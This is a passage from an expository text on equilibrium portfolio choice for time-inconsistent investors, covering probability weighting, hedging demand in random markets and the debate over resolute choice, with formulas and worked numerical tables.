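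For exponential utility and dollar holdings that do not depend on wealth, these conditions lead directly to the equation for s. So does the marginal rate of substitution (MRS). If the dollar holding depends only on time, final wealth is normal, and the investor's certainty equivalent is

current wealth + expected gain − (1/η) log M(√V),

where V is η² times the remaining dollar variance. Setting the slope of her indifference curve equal to the market's rate of exchange between reward and variance gives s = √V M/M′ again.

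The master equations also cover criteria for which nobody had found an equilibrium. Liang and Yuan apply them to an investor who weighs expected wealth against expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fixed fraction of outcomes.

### Log utility

Liang and colleagues' condition on the MRS is easy to apply when the investor chooses what share of wealth to invest. The results below for log and power utility are direct calculations from that condition, not theorems of Hu and colleagues.

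If the share depends only on time, the logarithm of wealth growth is y − v/2 + √v Z, where Z is a standard normal shock. Under the weighted probabilities Z has mean m, so with log utility the logarithm of the certainty equivalent per dollar is

y − v/2 + m√v,

and effective risk aversion is

2 MRS = 1 − m/√v.

If m = 0, as it is for any symmetric weighting function, effective risk aversion is 1 at every date, so the investor follows Merton's rule with γ = 1. This holds however strongly she exaggerates small probabilities, because the extra weights on the best and worst outcomes cancel in the average of log wealth.

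If m is negative, the investor shows first-order risk aversion, as under disappointment aversion, with −m in place of the constant k. Holding no stock is then the only deterministic equilibrium, however high the stock's expected return is.

If m is positive, no deterministic equilibrium exists. Just before T, so little variance remains that the gain from extra risk, which is proportional to standard deviation, exceeds every penalty. A larger position is then always better, even in a stock with no expected excess return. Portfolio limits would restore an equilibrium. In the example market, with no borrowing or short selling, an optimistic log investor would hold 100% in stock throughout.

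Small differences between weighting functions therefore lead to completely different portfolios. The table compares three weighting functions for a log investor in the example market. The second is Prelec's function, w(p) = exp(−(−log p)^α), with α = 0.65. The last column gives the minimum time the final self must keep her share fixed for buying stock to be worthwhile.

| Weighting function | Weight of the best 1% | Weight of the worst 1% | m | Final self buys stock if her period exceeds |
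|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, δ = 0.61 | 5.5% | 8.8% | −0.26 | 9 months |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 6.7% | 4.9% | −0.05 | 10 days |
| Symmetric, N(N⁻¹(p)/√2) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 | any length |

In continuous time, the first two investors hold no stock, and the third borrows an amount equal to half her wealth to hold 150% in stock. No experiment could reliably tell whether a person's m is −0.05 or 0, so these results call for the same caution as the disappointment threshold. The last column is more informative in practice. It shows that a commitment of less than two weeks is enough to make stock attractive to the second investor, whereas the first needs most of a year.

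The same reasoning settles a question that Liang and Yuan left open about their investor who fears expected shortfall. They look for equilibria in which she invests a wealth-independent fraction of what she owns above some floor. They suspect, correctly, that their equation has no positive solution, so no equilibrium of this kind includes stock. Her criterion amounts to linear utility with extra weight on the worst outcomes, so her m is negative. The remaining variance is zero at T and, while small, can grow backward from T only at a rate proportional to its current size, so it stays at zero.

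### Why dollars and shares disagree

With the symmetric weighting function N(N⁻¹(p)/√2), a log investor ignores the weighting, but an exponential-utility investor holds half as much stock as without it, because the factor s of Hu and colleagues is ½. Although s does not depend on the utility function, the two results are compatible because they are based on different deviations.

In Hu and colleagues' test, later selves keep their planned dollar holdings, so a dollar that the deviating self gains adds one dollar to final wealth in every outcome. Under log utility, that dollar is worth most in the worst outcomes, and probability weighting gives those outcomes more weight. If later selves instead keep their planned shares of wealth, the gain raises final wealth by the same percentage in every outcome. Log utility then rises by the same amount in every outcome, so the weights do not matter.

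With exponential utility no such conflict arises, because the equilibrium holding in dollars does not depend on wealth.

A slightly larger family of weighting functions shows how much the utility function matters when the control is the share of wealth. Let

w(p) = N((N⁻¹(p) + m)/b).

Weighting then turns the standard normal shock into a normal shock with mean m and standard deviation b. Functions of this kind are known as generalised Wang transforms. With m = 0 and b = √2, this is Hu and colleagues' example. For CRRA utility, effective risk aversion is

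1 + (γ − 1)b² − m/√v.

When m = 0, the investor follows Merton's rule with a different constant in place of γ. For b² = 2, this constant is 2γ − 1, so an investor with γ = 4 behaves as if γ were 7. She holds 21% in stock, compared with 37.5% without weighting and 19% if Merton's share were halved. Exaggerating both tails makes her hold less stock when γ is above 1 and more when it is below 1. With b² = 2 and γ below ½, she likes the exaggerated spread so much that no deterministic equilibrium exists.

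The factor of one half is a fair approximation in either formulation for investors with γ well above 1, but it is misleading for log utility, where the true adjustment in shares is zero.

### Several equilibria when weighting fades

Hu and colleagues began with a guess about final wealth, so they could not rule out other equilibria, and they called uniqueness a very challenging question. *Time-Consistent Portfolio Selection for Rank-Dependent Utilities in an Incomplete Market* (Wei, Xia and Zhao, 2024) makes progress on it for CRRA utility and constant market coefficients. If w does not change over time, there is at most one deterministic equilibrium with a nonzero holding, and an ordinary differential equation determines it. If w changes over time, there may be infinitely many. They correspond to the positive solutions of a singular equation, and all the other solutions can be found from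 the largest. The published version, *Time-Consistent Portfolio Selection for Rank-Dependent Utilities in a Constrained Market*, restricts portfolios to a closed convex set, for example when the investor may not borrow or sell short.

The MRS condition provides a simple example of how this happens. Take a log investor whose pessimism fades as the terminal date approaches, according to

m(t) = −cλ√(T−t)

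for some constant c between 0 and 1. One equilibrium is to hold 1 − c times Merton's share at every date. To check this, note that with such a share √v equals (1−c)λ√(T−t), so effective risk aversion is 1 + c/(1−c) = 1/(1−c). If c is 1 or more, the only deterministic equilibrium is to hold no stock. The limit c < 1 is the condition that Hu and colleagues impose near the terminal date.

Even with c below 1, holding no stock remains an equilibrium, because every self before T has a negative m and holds no stock if her successors hold none. A family of other equilibria lies between these two, with the stock share falling gradually to zero as T approaches. Later selves then leave little variance for earlier selves, so the earlier selves invest less. The table shows one of these equilibria for c = ½ in the example market, where Merton's share for log utility is 150%.

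| Years to go | Largest equilibrium | One of the others | No stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 75% | 27% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 75% | 15% | 0% |
| 0 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Value of an initial 100 | 125 | 115 | 100 |

Exponential utility leads to the same equation, and hence the same family of solutions, in Hu and colleagues' setting if w is a Wang transform with b = 1. Their existence proof yields the largest solution, because the others fall below every straight line near T.

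Wei and colleagues also address the choice among the equilibria. Cheng and colleagues, who select the equilibrium with the highest initial value when expected risk aversion is infinite, describe Wei and colleagues' paper as the only earlier one to study such a choice for a time-inconsistent control problem. In the example, the largest equilibrium has the highest value at every date before T, so every self would choose it, though again no self can bring it about alone.

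(Another approach with weights that vary over time, in *Forward Rank-Dependent Performance Criteria* (2019), lets the preferences evolve in such a way that plans stay consistent.)

### A weighting function with jumps

Neo-additive weighting gives extra weight only to the single best and worst outcomes, whereas the smooth functions above give large weights to outcomes near the top and bottom of the distribution. An investor might, for example, put 5% of the total weight on the best outcome, 5% on the worst, and spread the remaining 90% over all outcomes according to their true probabilities. The function w is then a straight line with jumps at both ends, so it lacks the smoothness that Hu and colleagues assume.

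*Dynamic Portfolio Selection and Asset Pricing Under Neo-Additive Probability Weighting* (*Management Science*) compares how precommitted, naive and sophisticated investors who weight probabilities this way trade a stock and a safe asset. The precommitted investor follows a loss-exit strategy, leaving the stock market after losses. This gives her final wealth a positive skew, with a limited downside and a long upper tail. The sophisticated investor is less willing to hold stock than the other two.

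The weight placed on the worst outcome helps to explain these results. If an investor keeps a fixed share of her wealth in stock, her final wealth is lognormal and can be arbitrarily close to zero. With CRRA utility and γ above 1, any positive weight on that worst case makes this strategy worse than holding cash. A precommitted investor can avoid the problem by setting a floor for her wealth and selling all her stock when she reaches it. However, a later self at the floor judges her prospects from her current wealth and may want to buy stock again with a lower floor. A sophisticated investor foresees this, so she cannot rely on the floor that makes stock attractive to a precommitted investor.

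Naive investors can behave even more strangely under probability weighting than under the mean-variance criterion. *Until the Bitter End* (Ebert and Strack, 2015) studies naive investors who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice, which includes probability weighting. If the market offers a rich enough set of strategies, these investors postpone their trading decisions forever, because at every date they can find a plan with a small chance of a large gain and enough skew to make them continue. Ebert and Strack consider this prediction unrealistic. It is a good reason not to combine strong probability weighting with complete naivety in a model of real investors, though it does not show which assumption is wrong.

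The neo-additive study also covers how the three types would affect stock prices, using model economies in which one representative investor stands for the whole market and so must hold all the stock. With a precommitted investor, stock returns show a reversal effect, in which high returns tend to follow low ones, and the initial stock price is lower than with a naive or sophisticated investor.

A preference that leads one investor to buy more stock need not raise the stock's price when everyone shares that preference. The precommitted investor is more willing to own stock than the sophisticated one when prices are given, but a whole market cannot sell after a loss, because somebody has to hold the stock. The price probably has to fall far enough after bad news to persuade the representative investor to keep holding it, which would raise later returns and make the stock riskier to own from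 the start.

Sun (2025), in *CAPM and Skewness Pricing Under Probability Weighting*, uses the generalised Wang transform to study the capital asset pricing model, in which an asset's expected return depends on how strongly it moves with the market. Sun finds that the model still holds when risk-averse investors weight probabilities differently from one another, and that probability weighting can make positively skewed assets expensive by raising the average return investors perceive. In a deterministic equilibrium, a preference for skewness cannot affect the choice of strategy, because every deterministic strategy produces lognormal wealth.

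## Markets whose conditions change at random

A strategy whose portfolio shares depend only on time leads to lognormal wealth as long as the market's coefficients follow a known path. In practice, volatility can double within weeks, nobody knows what stocks will return on average over the next twenty years, and an investor's attitude to risk may change.

Suppose that the stock in the running example (σ = 20%, r = 0, T = 20 years) will return either 9% or 3% a year throughout, with equal probability, and that the investor keeps 37.5% of her wealth in it. The remaining reward y is then either 0.675 or 0.225. Wealth growth is lognormal in each case, but today she faces an equal mixture of the two distributions, which is not lognormal. No single pair of v and y describes this mixture, so the marginal rate of substitution between them no longer determines her portfolio. If she also adjusts her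 stock share in response to news about the market, v becomes random too. If that news is correlated with the stock's returns, the same shock changes both her wealth and her prospects.

### Merton's hedging demand

Merton showed in the early 1970s that when market conditions change at random, an investor with expected utility still holds a myopic share, which suits today's conditions, and adds a hedging demand, which protects her against changes in them.

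A variant of the running example gives an idea of its size. For the first ten years λ is 0.3, as before. For the last ten it is constant again, but its level depends on how the stock has done:

λ² = 0.09 − 0.006 B(10),

where B(10) is the sum of the stock's shocks over the first decade. (This makes λ² negative in about one case in a million, which one can ignore.) If the first decade is one standard deviation worse than expected, the stock's expected return rises from 6% to 6.6%. If it is one standard deviation better, the expected return falls to 5.3%.

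During the first decade, a CRRA investor with γ = 4 holds 40.3% in stock instead of 37.5%. Better opportunities follow a bad decade, so the stock is less risky for someone investing for twenty years than its volatility suggests. An investor with γ below 1 holds less than her myopic share, because she would rather have money to invest when opportunities are good. With log utility these two effects cancel, and the investor holds Merton's share for current conditions however they change.

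### A utility function for each distribution

Finding the hedging demand without expected utility requires knowing how much the investor values extra wealth in each outcome. For an expected-utility maximiser, this value comes from the utility function, while for other preferences it comes from the derivative of the investor's objective with respect to the distribution of wealth.

Suppose that the investor faces a distribution P of final wealth, and someone replaces a small fraction s of it by another distribution Q. The value of her prospects changes, to first order, by

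s [ E_Q[u_P(X)] − E_P[u_P(X)] ]

for some function u_P. Mark Machina introduced this function in 1982 and called it the local utility function. For small changes around P, the investor ranks distributions exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with utility u_P would. For large changes she does not, because u_P itself depends on P. Under expected utility, u_P is the ordinary utility function for every P. Under the mean-variance criterion, the slope of u_P at wealth x is 1 − γ(x − E_P[X]), which is the value of an extra dollar that determined the precommitted investor's strategy.

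In *Dynamic portfolio selection for nonlinear law-dependent preferences*, Liang and colleagues use this derivative to state an equilibrium condition that also holds in random markets. Let u_t be the local utility function at the distribution of final wealth that the self at date t faces, and let

M = W(T) u_t′(W(T)).

Per unit of probability, M/100 is the value to her of 1% more final wealth in a given outcome. Let Z be the amount by which her expectation of M moves per unit of the stock's shock at date t. When she chooses shares of wealth, the condition is

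(λ − a) E_t[M] + Z = 0.

Each term describes one effect of raising the exposure slightly for a moment. The additional expected return is worth λE_t[M]. The term −aE_t[M] is the cost of volatility to compound growth. The term Z reflects the fact that extra exposure pays off when the stock rises. If extra wealth is worth less to her after a rise than after a fall, Z is negative and she wants less exposure. (For dollar holdings the compounding term is absent, and the condition is λE_t[u_t′] + Z = 0, with Z now the sensitivity of the expected marginal value of a dollar.)

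A rise in the stock affects the expectation of M in two ways. It makes the investor richer, and it may change the conditions under which she will invest from then on. For CRRA utility the effect of being richer is (1 − γ)a, in proportion to E_t[M]. If H stands for the proportional effect of changed conditions, the equilibrium exposure is

a = (λ + H)/γ.

Here λ/γ is the myopic part and H/γ is the hedging demand. In a market with known coefficients, H is zero and the formula reduces to Merton's rule. In the two-decade example, H is 0.0225, which produces the increase from 37.5% to 40.3%.

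Liang and colleagues prove that a strategy that satisfies the condition is an equilibrium if the local utility functions are concave and some technical requirements hold, including one on Z. Probability theory generally determines a sensitivity like Z only for almost every date, but each self needs it at exactly her own date. For random markets, Liang and colleagues therefore use a slightly weaker definition of equilibrium, due to Yushi Hamaguchi. It applies the test at almost every date and averages the gain from deviating over any set of circumstances that could occur on that date.

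### Weighted utility and a pair of backward equations

The weighted-utility investor has CRRA utility with risk aversion ρ and gives each outcome X the weight X^c. With known coefficients, she follows Merton's rule with ρ − 2c in place of γ. In a random market, the equilibrium condition of Liang and colleagues gives her the exposure

a = (λ + w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂)/(ρ − 2c), with w₁ = −c/(1−ρ) and w₂ = 1 − w₁.

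The hedging term has two parts because her certainty equivalent contains two expectations, E[X^c] and E[X^(1−ρ+c)]. Write r₁ = c and r₂ = 1 − ρ + c for the two powers, and Y₁ and Y₂ for the logarithms of the expected values of future wealth growth raised to these powers. Then Z₁ and Z₂ are the sensitivities of Y₁ and Y₂ to the stock's shocks, and the four unknowns satisfy

dYᵢ = −[rᵢ(aλ − a²/2) + ½(rᵢa + Zᵢ)²] dt + Zᵢ dB, Yᵢ(T) = 0.

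These are backward stochastic differential equations. An ordinary stochastic differential equation starts from a known value and moves forward under random shocks. A backward equation instead fixes the final value, here zero, and its solution must be a process that reaches that value with certainty without using information about the future. To do this, the process must respond to each shock in the right way, so its sensitivity Zᵢ is part of the solution. When λ is not random, both sensitivities are zero and the equations become ordinary differential equations.

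A CRRA investor needs only one such equation, with the power 1 − γ. The weighted-utility investor must solve both together, because each contains the exposure a, which depends on both sensitivities. There is no general theorem that pairs of equations with squared sensitivities have solutions. Liang and colleagues prove existence under the extra assumption that news never changes the investor's estimate of total investment opportunities (the integral of λ² over the whole horizon) by more than a small amount. They considered assuming a small λ instead, but rejected that as economically unreasonable.

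In the two-decade example, the sensitivities are constant during the first decade, and the equations can be solved by hand. With ρ = 0 and c = −½, the certainty equivalent is the average of √X divided by the average of 1/√X. Since ρ − 2c = 1, the weighted-utility investor holds the same 150% in stock as a log investor if λ stays at 0.3. When later opportunities depend on the stock's performance, the log investor still holds 150%, but the weighted-utility investor reduces her share to 146%. She values an extra 1% of wealth most in extreme outcomes, good or bad, and better opportunities make these more likely by leading her to take more risk. Because opportunities improve after the stock has fallen, she values extra wealth more after a fall than after a rise, so she holds less stock.

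The investor who maximises E[log R] − (κ/2)Var[log R], where R is gross wealth growth, also departs from Merton's portfolio.

| Investor | Share in stock if λ stays at 0.3 | Share in the first decade if later λ is random |
|---|---|---|
| CRRA utility, γ = 1 | 150% | 150% |
| Weighted utility, ρ = 0, c = −½ | 150% | 146% |
| CRRA utility, γ = 4 | 37.5% | 40.3% |
| Mean and variance of log returns, κ = 3 | 37.5% | 42.4% |

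The log-return investor hedges almost twice as much as a CRRA investor whose portfolio is otherwise the same. For the CRRA investor, better investment opportunities make up for a decade of poor returns only to the extent that they raise her certainty equivalent, which fully deducts for the extra risk she will take. The log-return investor's hedge depends instead on expected log growth, which deducts much less for risk.

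These differences are modest. The three investors in the earlier comparison all held 88% in stock, although they chose differently between Allais's lotteries. In the two-decade market, they hold 91.9% (CRRA utility), 91.8% (weighted utility) and 93.4% (mean and variance of log returns) during the first decade. An observer would need exceptionally good data to tell them apart by their portfolios.

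### Changes that the stock cannot hedge

If changes in conditions are independent of the stock's shocks, holding more or less stock gives no protection against them, and the hedging demand disappears. Random conditions can still affect the portfolio through effective risk aversion.

In *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection Under Beliefs-Dependent Utilities*, Chen, Guan and Liang (2025) let both the market and the investor's utility function depend on an observable regime, such as a bull or bear market, that changes at random dates. The investor works out a certainty equivalent for each regime that might prevail at T and averages these, weighted by the regimes' probabilities, much as an investor with uncertain risk aversion does. Unlike that investor, she gradually receives information about which risk aversion will apply.

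With CRRA utility, the investor's exposure is the current λ divided by a weighted average of the possible risk aversions. Each risk aversion is weighted by the probability that its regime will prevail at T, times the corresponding certainty equivalent. Her share therefore lies between the two shares Merton's rule would give in the current market, one for each risk aversion. If risk aversion is the same in both regimes, she holds Merton's share for the current regime.

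Suppose risk aversion is 2 in a bull market and 6 in a bear market, the stock's coefficients are μ = 6% and σ = 20% in both, and each regime lasts two years on average.

| Years to go | Share in a bull market | Share in a bear market |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 38% | about 38% |
| 1 | about 46% | about 32% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% |

Five years before T, the current regime is almost no help in predicting the regime at T. As T approaches, the current regime becomes more likely to be the final one, so the share rises in a bull market and falls in a bear market. The numerical experiment in the preprint *Equilibrium portfolio selection under beliefs-dependent utilities* (2024) has the same pattern.

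A similar simplification helps Cao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets*. Their investor maximises

E[−e^(−ζ log R)/ζ] − (κ/2) Var[log R].

The first term looks like exponential utility, but e^(−ζ log R) is R^(−ζ), so it is CRRA utility of wealth growth with risk aversion 1 + ζ. The interest rate, expected return and volatility all depend on a factor that moves at random. The market is incomplete, which means that the investor cannot insure against every movement of the factor by trading the stock. If the factor is independent of the stock, effective risk aversion is

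1 + ζ + κ/E_t[R^(−ζ)].

Cao and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy is an equilibrium. The expectation in the formula is 1 at T. At earlier dates it is usually lower, because the investor expects her wealth to grow, so she is more cautious when the horizon is long. With ζ = 1, κ = 2 and the constant coefficients of the running example, her share rises from 31.6% with twenty years to go to 37.5% at the end. Cao and colleagues also find a slight rise in their numerical example with a random factor.

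The last case of this type uses generalised disappointment aversion, under which an outcome is disappointing if it falls below δ times the value of the prospect. Liang and colleagues let the expected return change once, from μ₁ to μ₂, at a random date independent of the stock's shocks. The investor sees the change when it happens, so from then on she faces a market with known coefficients and her strategy is the deterministic equilibrium for μ₂.

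Before the change, she faces a mixture of lognormal distributions, one for each date on which the change might still occur. A short deviation moves the reward and variance of every component in the same way. She therefore averages the marginal effects of reward and of variance over all these dates, using their probabilities given that the change has not happened yet. Her exposure is λ₁ times the ratio of the two averages. Both averages depend on her own later exposures, so she again needs a strategy that is a best response to itself. Liang and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove one exists.

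In this equilibrium the share jumps at an unpredictable date, so it is not deterministic. Before the change, the share never exceeds Merton's share for μ₁. The proof doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique. It assumes that both expected returns are positive, that the change may or may not happen before T, and that δ differs from 1. It also requires CRRA utility with risk aversion below 1, which excludes investors with log utility or higher risk aversion. When δ = 1, holding no stock remains an equilibrium, for the same reason as in a market with known coefficients.

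### Learning about the expected return

An investor who doesn't know the stock's expected return can learn about it by watching the price. Each rise in the price leads her to expect somewhat higher returns, so her wealth and her investment opportunities improve together, the opposite of what happens in the two-decade example. An expected-utility investor with γ above 1 therefore holds less stock.

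Suppose that her initial estimate of μ is normally distributed with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 2%. If σ = 20%, even twenty years of observation reduce that standard deviation only to 1.8%, because the shocks hide the trend. Under CRRA utility her optimal exposure is

a = λ̂/[γ + (γ − 1)s²(T − t)],

where λ̂ is her current estimate of λ and s² the variance of her uncertainty about it. With γ = 4 she begins with 32.6% in stock instead of 37.5%. If her estimate is still 6% after ten years, she holds 35.1%.

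The investor treats uncertainty about μ like any other risk. Many people dislike it more than a risk with known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The smooth ambiguity model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji represents this aversion by evaluating the prospect separately for each possible μ, applying a further concave function to each result, and then averaging. Applying this further function generally makes plans time-inconsistent.

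In *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection for Smooth Ambiguity Preferences*, Guan, Liang and Xia (2025) study the equilibrium for an investor who has these preferences and updates her beliefs about μ by Bayes' rule. They show that her strategy consists of a myopic demand and two hedging demands. They also prove a verification theorem, which gives conditions under which a candidate strategy is an equilibrium, and find an explicit solution when her initial beliefs are normally distributed.

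### Random volatility and uncertain risk aversion

The myopic holding can stay constant even when volatility is random. In the Heston model, the squared volatility V fluctuates around a long-run level and the stock's expected excess return is ξV, where ξ is a constant. Merton's formula divides the excess return by the squared volatility, so V cancels. Under exponential utility with absolute risk aversion γ, the myopic dollar holding is ξ/γ when the interest rate r is zero.

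Kang, Gou and Huang (2024), in *Equilibrium reinsurance and investment strategies for insurers with random risk aversion*, combine this market with uncertainty about γ. Their insurer, which averages certainty equivalents, also chooses how much of its insurance risk to pass on to a reinsurer. At r = 0 its dollar holding of stock is

(ξ + qν E[G])/E[γ].

Here q is the correlation between the stock and its variance, ν is the volatility of V, and G measures, for each γ, how an increase in V affects the expected exponential of losses. A negative G means that the insurer benefits. (A positive interest rate multiplies the whole expression by e^(−r(T−t)).)

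The myopic part depends on γ only through its mean, as it does for exponential utility with constant volatility, but the hedging part depends on the whole distribution of γ. Solving Kang and colleagues' equations gives the size of the hedging demand in their base case, where volatility averages about 15% and the correlation q is −0.5.

| Distribution of γ | Hedging demand as a percentage of the myopic holding |
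|---|---|
| Known | +0.6% |
| 0.5 or 4, even odds | +0.2% |
| 0.5 with probability 80%, 4 with probability 20% | −0.2% |

In all three cases the hedge is negligible, because a shock to V loses half its effect in about seven weeks. The hedge changes sign because an investor benefits from a larger V only if she holds less than twice her ideal amount of stock. At twice that amount, the risk cancels the whole reward. When γ averages 1.2, the insurer holds more than three times the amount that would suit γ = 4. A larger V is therefore harmful at γ = 4, and the effect is strong enough to reverse the sign of the average.

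This reversal also limits where Kang and colleagues' existence result applies. Their result for a finite number of possible γ assumes that G is never positive and that a further inequality between the parameters holds. With the 80% and 20% odds they use as a numerical example, G is positive for γ = 4. The theorem therefore does not establish that their formula gives an equilibrium in this case, although it may well do so.

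### Correlated factors

The incomplete market of Cao and colleagues is much harder to analyse when the factor is correlated with the stock. The investor's exposure then includes two hedging terms, one for the expected utility of growth and one for expected log growth, which enters through the variance. These terms lead to two backward equations that depend on each other, as with weighted utility. Cao and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if portfolios must stay within fixed bounds, but existence without such bounds is still an open question.

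They therefore approximate the solution for small correlations using the solution for an independent factor. Under additional regularity conditions, the error is of the order of the squared correlation, so halving the correlation reduces the error bound to about a quarter. This is a practical compromise, since the independent case requires solving only one equation at a time. In their numerical examples with negative correlation, the share in stock falls as T approaches instead of rising slightly. This agrees with earlier results for the mean and variance of log returns, where the investor gradually removes her hedge as less time remains for conditions to change.

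In *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues keep the market constant and let the investor's risk aversion change with a factor she observes, such as her health or the state of the economy. This factor may be correlated with the stock. For each value the factor might take at time T, she computes the certainty equivalent of her final wealth given that value. She then averages these certainty equivalents, or some increasing function of them.

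The investor's equilibrium strategy has a myopic part and a preference-hedging part, which accounts for future changes in her risk aversion. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues work out the case in which the logarithm of relative risk aversion follows a Brownian motion with drift. Neither part has a fully explicit formula in this case, so they approximate the solution with neural networks. They find that the drift of risk aversion and its correlation with the stock together determine the sign and size of the hedging demand. They prove that any sufficiently regular solution of their equations yields an equilibrium, but not that a solution exists.

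The criterion has a side effect that a simple case brings out. Suppose that the factor has no influence on risk aversion, which is always 4, but has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with the stock. Let the investor average the logarithms of her certainty equivalents. One would expect her to follow Merton's rule and hold 37.5% in stock. But each certainty equivalent assumes a particular final level of the factor, and this level already reveals part of the stock's performance. The criterion applies a risk aversion of 4 only to the part that remains unknown, and treats the rest as a log investor would. Her effective risk aversion is

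γ − (γ − 1)q²,

where q is the correlation. It equals 3.25 in this example, and she holds 46% in stock. Part of what appears to be hedging against changes in preferences can therefore come from the way the criterion conditions on the factor. To isolate the effect of changing risk aversion, one should compare the equilibrium with this 46% and not with Merton's share.

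## Resolute choice, recursive utility and other answers to time inconsistency

Playing an equilibrium against later selves can leave an investor worse off. Judged from the start, the equilibrium was worth a quarter less to the mean-variance investor than her precommitted plan, and it kept the disappointment-averse investor out of a market in which nearly all her selves would have liked to invest. Some philosophers and economists therefore argue that a rational person would carry out the better plan. Others look for preferences under which the conflict between selves never arises.

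### Allais's choices in a decision tree

The dispute is easiest to follow in Allais's second pair of lotteries, C and D, here with 5 million francs as the lowest prize. The investor has an 89% chance of receiving 5 million at once and an 11% chance of getting to choose between a sure 100 million and a lottery L, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and 5 million otherwise. Planning to take the sure sum amounts to choosing C, and planning to take L amounts to choosing D. The first pair, A and B, has the same tree except that the 89% branch pays 100 million.

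The weighted-utility investor with ρ = 0.2 and c = −0.75 made Allais's choices, A and D. L by itself is worth 92.5 million to her, so if she considers only what lies ahead, she takes the sure 100 million in both trees. That was her plan in the first tree, but in the second she had planned to take L. Switching there gives her C, worth 5.82 million to her at the start, instead of D, worth 5.86 million.

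Three assumptions produce this conflict:

- Reduction: she judges a plan only by the probabilities it gives to the final outcomes.
- Consistency: she carries out the plan that she ranks highest at the start.
- Consequentialism: her choice at a decision point depends only on what she can still obtain there, and not on the rest of the tree.

Peter Hammond showed in the 1980s that consistency and consequentialism lead to expected utility. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a short version of the argument that includes reduction in the definition of consistency. Consequentialism requires the investor to make the same choice between 100 million and L in both trees. Consistency and reduction require that choice to agree with her ranking of A and B and with that of C and D. The two rankings must therefore match, as the independence axiom requires.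 Expected utility follows if her preferences are also continuous and she prefers more money to less. Those who side with Hammond conclude that Allais's choices are a mistake.

A common argument for that conclusion is that other people can exploit an investor with such preferences. Suppose she owns C and pays a small fee to exchange it for D. If she then reaches the decision, she pays up to 7.5 million to exchange L for the sure 100 million. She is back where she began, but has paid twice. This happens only to a naive investor. A sophisticated investor foresees the second exchange and refuses the first, while one who sticks to her plan refuses the second. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these two to the other.

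### Risks already borne

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) keeps reduction and consistency but rejects consequentialism. At the decision in the second tree, Machina's investor still takes into account the 89% chance of 5 million that did not come up. She compares L with 100 million as parts of the original lottery, that is, D with C, and takes L. Gul and Lantto quote Machina's reason: a risk that she has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant. On this view, consequentialism is the independence axiom in another form, so it is not a neutral argument against people who reject that axiom.

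Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss, but her son argues that she should toss again because she still prefers a toss to handing the treat over. If she ignored the past, she would have to agree, and would never stop tossing. The sensible answer is that he has had his chance. Gul and Lantto reply that such examples depend on fairness and an indivisible prize, and may have little to do with rational attitudes to risk.

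Edward McClennen defended a related position in 1990, which he called resolute choice. His investor may admit that the sure 100 million would look better to someone making the decision afresh. She takes L anyway, because it was her plan and because people who carry out their plans do better, judged from the start, than people who must plan around their own changes of mind. She keeps to the plan by resolve alone, without the contract or trustee that precommitment requires.

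Critics argue that if someone prefers the sure sum when she reaches the decision, her earlier intention gives her no reason to refuse it unless she still endorses that intention. A defender of Machina can answer that she does endorse it, because her preferences take account of the risk she has already borne. McClennen has to say that following a good plan is itself rational, whatever she would now prefer if she had no plan.

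People do not seem to be resolute by default. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, a working paper that combines brokerage records with experiments, compares people's plans with what they later do. They typically plan to keep taking risk after gains and to stop after losses, but then they sell winners early and chase losses. More of them accept a risk when they can commit to their initial strategy, which suggests that some foresee they would otherwise abandon it.

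### How much the past should count

A resolute mean-variance investor also has to decide when her plan began. In the earlier example, an investor whose $100 had grown to $240 after ten years could hold only $17 in stock under her original plan. Someone with the same wealth, horizon and attitude to risk who makes her plan today starts with $92 in stock. If all past risks count, it is unclear why the second investor should ignore those she took before today.

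Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, raise another objection. They prove that after an event with a low probability, the smooth preferences of Machina's investor come arbitrarily close to expected utility. This is because, when only a small part of the original distribution is still undecided, she ranks the ways of filling it by expected utility, using the local utility function of the whole plan. In continuous time any particular price path has a vanishing probability, so this happens almost immediately. The resolute mean-variance investor, for example, minimises her expected squared distance from a target of $251 for twenty years. Although she rejects the independence axiom at the start, she obeys it from then on, with a utility function that depends on the circumstances in which she made her plan.

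Gul and Lantto seek a compromise in which past risks may matter, but only if they changed what the investor can get. If her best lottery is still available at a later decision, and every alternative there was also available at the start, she has no reason for disappointment or elation and should still be content with that lottery. They call this weak consequentialism and prove that, given consistency, it is equivalent to betweenness.

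Another requirement concerns breaking problems into parts. Suppose a commuter has two equally good plans. She can drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving in the rain and walking in the sun should then be just as good. Without this property, she cannot choose what to do in the rain before knowing what she will do in the sun.

Weighted utility, disappointment aversion and the mixtures of two utility functions all satisfy betweenness, but the mean-variance criterion, rank-dependent utility and averages of certainty equivalents do not. For example, under the mean-variance criterion with γ = 0.04, a sure $100 is as good as a lottery with a mean of $125 and a variance of 1,250, but a coin toss between the two is worth only $96.90.

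Under betweenness, a resolute investor has to remember only one number, the certainty equivalent of her best initial plan, and keep judging outcomes against it. For the investor who mixed risk aversions 2 and 6, with an initial $100 and a horizon of twenty years, a numerical solution shows that this plan is worth about $124, compared with $123.4 in equilibrium, and starts with about 35% in stock instead of 33%. Forgetting the number lowers the plan's value to her by less than 1%.

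The case for resolute choice therefore depends on the investor's preferences. It is weak for the mean-variance investor, whose plan requires her to give up good investments because she has become rich, and much stronger for the disappointment-averse investor, who would otherwise hold no stock.

### A chain of certainty equivalents

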